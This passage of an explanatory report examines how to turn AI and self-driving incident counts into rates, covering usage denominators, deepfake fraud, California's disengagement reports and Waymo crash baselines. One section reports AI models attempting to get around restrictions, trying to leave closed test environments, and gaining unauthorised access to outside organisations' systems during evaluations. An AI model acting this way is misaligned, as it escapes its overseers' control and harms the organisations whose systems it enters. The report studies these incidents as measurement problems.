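Usage has clearly grown faster than these signs of trouble. It is less clear that AI has become safer per use, which Trout and colleagues think the figures suggest. Since $C = E \times h \times p$, dividing incidents by usage gives $h \times p$, and the recording probability $p$ may have fallen as well as the harm rate $h$. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is a major bias in AIID, as failures become routine and stop being news. If the chance that a failure appeared in these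 sources had dropped to a quarter of its 2023 level, the harm rate would have fallen by only about 22%, and if it had dropped to a fifth, the harm rate would not have fallen.

The company figures have a different problem, because a banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented. Trout and colleagues argue that including such cases inflates the incident index and makes their conclusion more cautious. Including them does raise the level of the index, but the effect on its trend depends on whether companies became better at catching misuse. The usage index can also grow for reasons unrelated to risk, because newer models process far more text while working on an answer.

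The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about an eighth. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement, but it is hard to have much confidence in an 80% fall when the best-matched pair of series shows such a small one.

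### Why attacks are harder to turn into rates

Accidents happen during normal use, which someone can at least try to count, but attackers don't report how often they use AI or how often they fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on investment scams that use deepfakes, and classified neither.

For cyberattacks, it was unclear even whether harm was rising or falling. In Verizon's annual reports, confirmed breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 between two consecutive years, while breaches at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The size of the firm was unknown for most breaches. The reports also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use AI.

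The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims may not recognise a deepfake. Older surveys also suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to the authorities or a consumer body. Security companies report steep increases in attempted deepfake fraud. None of these figures shows how many Americans scammers approached with a deepfake.

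Even a perfect count of attempts could produce a misleading rate. Suppose scammers make a million calls in one year and 1,000 people lose money. AI then makes calls so cheap that the scammers make 10 million, and 5,000 people lose money. The method would classify the trend as mitigating because the harm rate per call has halved, although AI has caused a fivefold increase in victims. Dividing by calls removes the effect of AI increasing the number of calls. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempted deepfake scams are growing faster than successful ones. That might mean that people are learning to spot them, or that scammers are making more careless attempts because each one costs almost nothing.

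Dividing by the number of residents would reveal the fivefold increase. But the population barely changes from year to year, and the simulation treats flat exposure as unclassifiable, however fast the harm rate rises. For attacks, reporting victims per resident and successes per attempt separately would be more useful than combining them into one label.

### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The count was published with little information about what to divide it by to get a rate. Many cases involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The cases included attempts to get around restrictions, some of them unsuccessful, and most were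 not known to have caused real-world harm.

According to Mills's unnamed sources, companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 30,000 incidents came from 300,000 runs, the models misbehaved in one run out of ten. If they came from 30 million, it was one in a thousand. Even the exact number of test runs wouldn't be enough to establish how often the models misbehave, because some of the incidents happened in real use, and companies design some tests to provoke bad behaviour.

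Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were tests in which it couldn't complete the task any other way. This rate can be used to estimate attempts in similar tests, but not in ordinary work, where a model seldom has to choose between leaving its environment and failing the task.

Anthropic has also published a count of serious incidents along with the number of records it searched. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September and described the searches:

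| Records searched | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access | about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| A much wider set of tests, training runs and logs | about 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, though three of the incidents are the same. The wide search was a good way to look for missed cases, and it found no others as serious. But the number of records it covered makes a poor denominator, because many were unrelated to cybersecurity, and in many of them the model presumably had no chance to reach an outside system. The narrower set is closer to a count of opportunities, but it was incomplete, and the fourth incident was in a group of records that the first search missed.

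Neither rate would predict much about the future. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Fixing that mistake could bring the rate for this kind of incident close to zero without any change in the models.

OpenAI disclosed its incidents in batches. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a batch from mid-September, when the company also introduced a process for reporting such problems internally. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had labelled two of the latest cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The timing of disclosures is therefore weak evidence of when the models misbehaved. Anyone comparing OpenAI's totals with Anthropic's four incidents would need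 to know how many runs each company had searched and how severe a case had to be to qualify.

OpenAI told Mills that it had paused training on its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. It did so without an incident rate, but it would need one to tell whether its next model is safer than the last.

### What developers publish and what is missing

Much of the public data on AI use comes from company announcements that outside groups, such as the research organisation Epoch AI, have collected. The series that Mengesha, Trout and their colleagues found run mostly to the end of 2025. Together with the results of Anthropic's tests, they give a fair idea of what outsiders have to work with:

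| Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT and monthly users of Gemini | How much each person uses the product and what for; weekly and monthly figures aren't comparable |
| Daily ChatGPT messages | What the messages are about; the series used by Trout and colleagues has no figure for 2023 |
| Total text processed by models | How many tasks or people it served |
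| Share of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | A regular series, and the same figure for Gemini, which had published none by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's ratings of responses about self-harm | Ratings for older models and for ordinary conversations |
| Banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | How much misuse went undetected, and how hard each company looked |
| Rates of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests | How often the same situations arise in real use |

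Business spending on AI models could also serve as a measure of exposure. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that it grew 25-fold from 2023 to 2025. But spending is an awkward measure because a company can run many more tasks for the same amount when prices fall.

The largest gap is in data on use by purpose, such as the number of medical conversations people have with a chatbot. Santoro adds that medical denominators should be split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group. For chatbots, splitting by age would matter at least as much. Businesses that use AI agents don't routinely publish how many tasks the agents attempt, and nobody has complete logs for models people download and run on their computers.

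Surveys can fill some of these gaps without the companies' help. In an October 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI at least once a week for mental health support. In another, from spring 2025, 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Such figures measure exposure to a broad kind of use across all products, unlike a single company's logs. Surveys are much less useful for rare and private events. In a survey of 10,000 people, a weekly share of 0.15% would be 15 respondents, some of whom probably wouldn't admit it.

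## Why California dropped self-driving disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California published both a count of problems with self-driving cars and a measure of exposure, a combination most AI incident data lack. Companies testing the cars on the state's public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves and how many disengagements they had. A disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode because of a failure or a safety concern. Journalists ranked companies by disengagements per mile. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports.

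### What companies had to report

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, mainly covered cases where the car detected a failure of its technology or where safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies also had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, such as the weather and traffic.

A lot of driving was exempt from reporting. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, lists driving on private roads and test tracks, in other states, in simulations, and with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Cars in commercial service were also exempt, because only companies with testing permits had to report, and only for driving under those permits. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle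 Regulations* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, so much of Waymo's driving must have fallen outside the reports.

The table gives some 2019 results, as Hawkins reported them, and some from the last full reporting period, December 2024 to November 2025. The later figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, which reproduces state data.

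| Period | Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Tesla | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| 2019 | Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| 2019 | Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 38.8 |
| 2024–25 | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 |
| 2024–25 | Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 |
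| 2024–25 | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 |

A safety ranking based on these rates would put Tesla first for 2019, although it made only a single demonstration run around its headquarters. Baidu would rank ahead of Waymo, but Baidu had only six disengagements, so chance could explain the difference (the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.12). Chance can't explain why Lyft's rate was 500 times Waymo's, but several factors that have little to do with safety could.

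### Deciding what counts

Each company had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. Until June 2018, Apple counted every disengagement, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*. Its cars had 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July, it counted only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

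Under the new definition, Apple's cars had one disengagement every 2,005 miles. Counting all the data gave one every 1.1 miles, as MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) points out. The cars may also have improved over the summer, but surely not enough to explain an 1,800-fold difference.

Even the DMV described its rule inconsistently. In 2026 it wrote that companies had been required to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, but the rule's own definition was much narrower.

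The equation $C = E \times h \times p$ shows why good mileage data couldn't solve this. With $p$ as the chance that a safety problem ends up in a company's report, comparing companies A and B gives

$$\frac{C_A/E_A}{C_B/E_B} = \frac{h_A}{h_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Dividing by miles removes differences in exposure, but the ratio $p_A/p_B$ remains, however accurately the companies count their miles, because each company uses its own discretion in deciding what to report. Fixing this would require a definition that leaves little to judgement, or an outsider who checks what each company left out.

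Test drivers also used discretion. Companies train them to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and many takeovers turn out to have been unnecessary. During testing, the software can also hand control to the driver when one of its internal checks fails, even though it could often handle the problem and continue. A careful company could therefore report far more disengagements than a careless one with the same technology.

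### Easy miles and hard miles

The rate also depended on where the cars drove. A company with ten disengagements in 10,000 city miles could halve its rate by adding 10,000 freeway miles without a disengagement. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while several competitors also tested in suburbs or on freeways.

Aurora's disengagement rate hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, falling from 11.5 to 10.6 per 1,000 miles. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, its chief executive, Urmson (2020), explained that the company did most of its testing in simulation and deliberately used real roads for increasingly complex situations. He wrote that in a typical mile, its cars met about three times as many vehicles as the year before and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. If so, the flat rate is consistent with a large improvement, but an outsider with only the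 miles and disengagements could not check his account.

A company could improve its disengagement rate more easily by choosing where to test than by building a better car. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told Hawkins that he could drive "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and do his real testing elsewhere. Arizona and Florida had no disclosure requirements, and most of Waymo's fleet was in Arizona at the time. Waymo's California figures covered only a small part of its testing, though this doesn't mean it went to Arizona to avoid the reports.

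Urmson told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagements puts pressure on test drivers. A driver who hesitates to take over may improve the company's disengagement rate but make a crash more likely.

These complaints came largely from companies with a stake in the matter, and some were inconsistent. Waymo (2019) publicised a 50% fall in its disengagement rate, to 0.09 per 1,000 miles. A year later, after the rate had fallen again, it said the metric provided no "relevant insights" into its technology. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid and others seemed "disingenuous". But the DMV had also warned against using the reports to compare companies.

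### What would have happened without the driver

Suppose that every company had used the same definition and driven the same roads. The reports would still have lacked the counterfactual, which here is what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. (This counterfactual removes the human supervisor, not the AI.) Two invented companies show the problem:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
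| Autonomous miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 10 |
| Crashes that would have followed without a takeover | 2 | 5 |

Company A's cars disengage ten times as often as Company B's, but Company B's cars would crash two and a half times as often without a driver. The state's reports contained only the first two rows of the table.

A company can estimate the third row by replaying each takeover in a simulator. Robohub lists the possible results. The driver may have had no reason to worry, or another road user may have been at fault. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that would have hurt nobody because the road happened to be empty. In the remaining cases, the car would have hit something, causing anything from a scratch to a death.

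Waymo published results from such simulations in October 2020, in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Matthew Schwall and colleagues. They covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a test driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. The simulations predicted another 29 that would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, which makes 47 in all:

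$$\frac{18 + 29}{6{,}100{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{130{,}000}$$

The 47 actual and prevented contacts amount to one every 130,000 miles, compared with one every 340,000 miles if only actual contacts are counted. The test drivers had apparently prevented more contacts than occurred. Eight of the 47 were, or would have been, serious enough to set off an airbag, and Waymo expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

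The 29 disengagements that would have ended in contact were probably a small share of the total. If Waymo's drivers disengaged as often around Phoenix as the company reported for California in 2019, they did so about 460 times, and the 29 were one in 16 of those. This is a rough guess because the roads and the reporting may have differed, but it suggests that the raw number of disengagements is a poor guide to crashes.

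The simulations also depended on assumptions about other people. Waymo could run its own software to see what the car would have done next, but it had to model how others would have reacted. If the simulated drivers braked sooner than real ones do, the count of 29 would have been too low, and if they braked later, too high. Waymo ran the simulations itself, so outsiders still had to trust the company's judgement, though it did publish its count of predicted contacts.

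Simulation became less important once cars drove without anyone at the wheel, though it is still useful for cars with test drivers. With no test driver to take over and prevent crashes, researchers could compare the cars' actual crash rates with those of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, makes this comparison.

### The rules of April 2026

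The California DMV removed disengagement reports in new regulations that took effect on April 28, 2026. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine reasons and that other measures are more closely related to safety.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which reports each kind of permit now requires:

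| Report | What companies must count | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Times a person took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; deployed cars that rely on a person to take over |
| Immobilizations | Stops in an active traffic lane after which a person had to drive or retrieve the car | Driverless tests; deployed driverless cars |
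| Braking events | Hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph | All tests, but not deployed cars |
| Collisions | Crashes that meet the federal reporting criteria | All |
| Miles travelled | Miles driven in autonomous mode | All |

Police can also issue notices when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass these on to the DMV.

The biggest improvement may be the mileage requirement for deployed cars. Together with collision reports, it should let the DMV calculate crash rates for commercial fleets without relying on the companies' own safety studies. The braking rule also leaves much less to judgement, because a computer can check it from the car's data. It applies when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

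A precise definition can still miss important events. San Francisco has virtually no streets with limits of 35 mph or more, apart from freeways, so SFMTA (2025), the city's transport agency, expected that the city would probably have no reportable braking events. Many pedestrians and cyclists use the slower streets, and a car can kill them at well below 35 mph. SFMTA also pointed out that hard braking is ambiguous, since it can be an excellent response to a surprise or the result of driving too fast.

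The new rule on reporting system failures excludes many harmless takeovers, but it may also exclude some of the most informative ones. SFMTA called the term "system failure" "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement". Suppose that all of a car's equipment works but its software misjudges a cyclist, and the test driver takes over. Under the old rule, this was clearly a disengagement if safety required the takeover. Under the new one, it counts only if the misjudgement is a "malfunction" or a degradation of the system's performance, and a company might reasonably argue that it is neither.

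San Francisco's agencies also wanted companies to break down their mileage by place, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) wanted separate figures by road type and time of day as well. The DMV did not adopt SFMTA's request for separate totals by county and large city. A company's crash rate could therefore fall simply because it moved more of its driving to freeways, just as the US aviation accident rate could fall when airlines flew a larger share of the hours.

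### What the old reports were good for

Some critics of the industry wanted to keep disengagement reports or extend them. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required them for deployed cars too, but the governor vetoed it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority included disengagement rates among the minimum measures it wanted the DMV to use. Years earlier, a campaigner in Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* described the reports as the public's only way to learn what happened when companies tested on public roads.

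There was a case for disengagement reports, because crashes are too rare to reveal much about a small test fleet. Robohub puts the human rate at roughly one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles. At that rate, Nuro would have expected about 0.3 accidents in its 157,561 miles, so a year without any would have been weak evidence that its cars were safe. Nuro reported 244 disengagements over the same distance, each with some account of the cause.

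Comparing a company with its own past also avoids some of the problems of ranking companies. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its rate roughly tripled. Consumer Watchdog took this as evidence that the company wasn't ready to carry passengers, but harder routes, new equipment or more cautious drivers could also have caused the increase. The DMV had good reason to ask Nuro what had changed, and the descriptions of individual disengagements, like the reports that pilots send to NASA, were a place to start looking for the answer.

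Under the new rules, monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. No figures from these reports seem to be public yet. In December 2025, SFMTA was concerned that the DMV was moving away from making such data available to independent researchers.

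## Comparing AI harm rates with human and other baselines

Researchers usually compare driverless cars with the average human driver. That baseline suits some questions, but there are at least four others, and a service can look safe against one and dangerous against another.

### Five baselines for one service

Suppose an invented robotaxi service has two crashes for every million miles its passengers travel.

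| Baseline | Crashes per million passenger miles | Compared with this baseline, the robotaxis have |
|---|---|---|
| Average local driver | 4.0 | half as many |
| Careful, sober driver in a modern car | 1.5 | a third more |
| Same service with last year's software | 1.6 | a quarter more |
| No service at all | 1.0 | twice as many |
| Best available alternative, here a bus | 0.4 | five times as many |

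The no-service baseline assumes that passengers would have covered a quarter of the miles by car, at the average driver's crash rate, and the rest by train or not at all, with no crashes. It is the closest of the five baselines to the counterfactual because it estimates what the same people would have done without the AI. The average driver's rate would give the same answer only if every passenger would otherwise have gone by car. The careful-driver baseline is a standard for the robotaxi to meet, but few passengers would otherwise have had a careful driver.

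People who seem to disagree about the evidence are sometimes just using different baselines. In response to a study, Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Responding to the same study in Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, objected that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year from human driving.

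Careful drivers are hard to use as a baseline because nobody knows how many miles people drive carefully. Police records show how many crashes involved drunk drivers, for example, but not how far people drove drunk or sober. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. The company says it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers without their mileage.

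Modern cars are easier to separate from older ones. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Limiting the comparison to newer cars therefore made little difference to the result.

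The choice of baseline might matter especially for Tesla, which compares its supervised driving system with the average driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that this average includes many people driving old cars without safety technology, and suggests comparing the system with manually driven Teslas.

### Building a baseline from crash reports

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by IIHS researchers in July 2026, is one of the most careful comparisons of automated vehicles with average drivers. The comparison had to account for two very different reporting rules. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold,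 which was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona, and they often don't report even those crashes. More than half of all US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, go unreported.

The researchers built their comparison in five steps:

1. They took 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that weren't really crashes (such as a parking gate arm hitting a car), or in which a person had been driving. After they dropped two more with missing descriptions, 736 crashes remained.
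3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, which together make 22% of the total.
4. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo was the only company with usable mileage figures, so the researchers calculated a rate for Waymo alone.
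5. For human drivers, they took police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates from the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

The two rates per million miles were

$$\frac{64}{49.96} \approx 1.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{901{,}525}{221{,}992} \approx 4.06$$

so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% interval runs from 60% to 75%. Both rates count vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice.

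The result depends on the third step. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample before the researchers removed the minor ones. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers confidently called reportable gives 0.5, 88% below the human rate.

Their judgement was subjective, but they could check it against the federal records, which listed police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. Many crashes that they counted against Waymo may therefore never have been reported to the police, so the 68% is probably a cautious estimate.

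The results differed by city:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Austin's figure is nearly worthless because it rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million. (The paper's text gives the difference as 3%, apparently because of rounding.)

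Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, while most of the human driving was in Los Angeles and Phoenix. This difference distorted the overall comparison only slightly. At the human crash rate for each area, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer and almost the same as the published figure.

The matching within each area was rougher. The San Francisco baseline includes Oakland and other nearby places, but Waymo drove mainly in the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the suburbs, the 35% is too low. The researchers couldn't match speed limits or time of day, because the human mileage data don't include them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow streets may have made Waymo's crashes less severe, but 41% of Waymo's crashes happened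 in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's figures cover more than five times as many miles. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
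| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The baseline uses passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%.

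Estimates of the human baseline in San Francisco differ widely. Waymo calculates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27, less than a fifth of that. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest is presumably because Waymo's baseline uses the city's busiest districts instead of the whole urban area.

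Waymo does better than human drivers with either baseline, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which one is used. It is 90% in Waymo's own calculation and 76% in that of Teoh and colleagues. Even Waymo's own injury rate for San Francisco, 0.67, is 47% below the lower human baseline, although Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

### Criticism and replies

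Six months before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) reported the doubts of several independent researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he hadn't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. IIHS has since provided an outside analysis, but it still used Waymo's mileage data.

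Liu also thought it unfair to compare slow city streets with human driving in general. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the right comparison is with human driving on city streets, which is what Waymo and IIHS both use. (The article's author disclosed that their wife works at Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.)

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles with no passengers. This lowers the injury rate because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole improvement.

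But empty miles also matter for the no-service baseline. If half the miles are empty, each mile a passenger rides requires two miles of driving, so the IIHS rate of 1.28 becomes 2.56 crashes per million passenger miles. That is only 37% below the rate for people driving their own cars. If passengers would otherwise have travelled more than 37% of these miles by train, on foot or not at all, the service would add crashes. The threshold would be higher if many of them would have taken human-driven taxis, which also drive empty miles.

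Whether Waymo causes a net rise in crashes depends on how its passengers would otherwise have traveled. Waymo argues that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause such a rise. This reasoning is wrong because a fleet that took all its passengers from trains would add crashes even if it barely increased total driving.

Another objection is that a software update could make the cars more dangerous, so Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major one. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions because splitting it would leave too few crashes to compare. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but those rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, so chance could easily explain the change. Waymo says it tests every major update before release, which is some reassurance but doesn't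 provide a crash rate for the new version.

Results from one city or company may not apply to another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much weight an insurer should give to Waymo's record in a particular city, as opposed to its record elsewhere. The estimates ranged from 12% to 46%, even with 116 million miles of data.

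The differences between companies' systems can be far larger. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

### How many miles rare deaths require

Zipper's article also reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. Whether this record is better or worse than that of human drivers depends on the unit:

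| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes against US road deaths | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, US | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 56 million miles |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, IIHS areas without freeways | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 45 million miles |
| Each death divided among the vehicles involved | 1 per 270 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |

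Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, used the comparison in the top row, which makes Waymo look worse. The Argument objected that this comparison mixes two units. If two human drivers collide and one person dies, the human figure counts one death over both cars' miles, but if one of the cars is a Waymo, the death counts against the Waymo's miles alone. The other three comparisons use the same unit on both sides, and Waymo looks better in all of them. But two crashes are too few to settle the matter, as both Raifman and Waymo accept.

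A simple rule shows how little a clean record can prove. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad rn = \ln 20 \approx 3$$

After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that the rate of fatal crashes is below $3/n$ per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

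IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, so by the rule of three, we can conclude only that the rate was below one per 17 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, a human fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. To show that it beats the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles, roughly three times the human average per fatal crash, without one.

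Each fatal crash raises the number of miles required. After two, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the fleet needs roughly 290 million miles. Distinguishing a small improvement from chance takes many more miles, about 3 billion if robotaxis were 20% safer than human drivers. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will be possible at around 2 billion.

Less severe crashes allow a comparison sooner. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death by June 2026, compared with the roughly 58 its baseline predicts. The Argument reasonably infers that deaths will probably turn out lower too. The inference could fail if self-driving cars had a rare kind of failure that killed people but seldom caused lesser injuries.

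### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. They can still compare the types of crashes these companies' cars have with those of human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did this with the federal reports, which cover every operator. Jang used a language model to sort 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type and compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

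Two kinds of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. The share involving a turn across another vehicle's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang treated as serious enough to report and how the human sample was weighted. The share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

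The single-vehicle result is better supported than the turning result. The language model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors would make the difference larger. The IIHS rates also support the result, since they imply that Waymo's single-vehicle share was 0.47 times the human share. For turning crashes, the federal data had no field that Jang could use to check the model's labels directly. A rougher check supported the turning result in the main comparisons, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the places and conditions in which the driverless cars operate.

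Jang also looked at which car hit the other in rear-end crashes. When one human driver runs into the back of another, there is one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1 for human drivers. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car.

This ratio can partly make up for missing mileage. If cars get hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, the number of times they are struck can serve as a measure of exposure. But a car that brakes abruptly may get hit more often, which would lower its ratio even if it ran into others as often as human drivers do. The IIHS study, which had mileage for Waymo, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, although chance could explain the difference. The study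 therefore gives no sign that being struck unusually often lowered Waymo's ratio.

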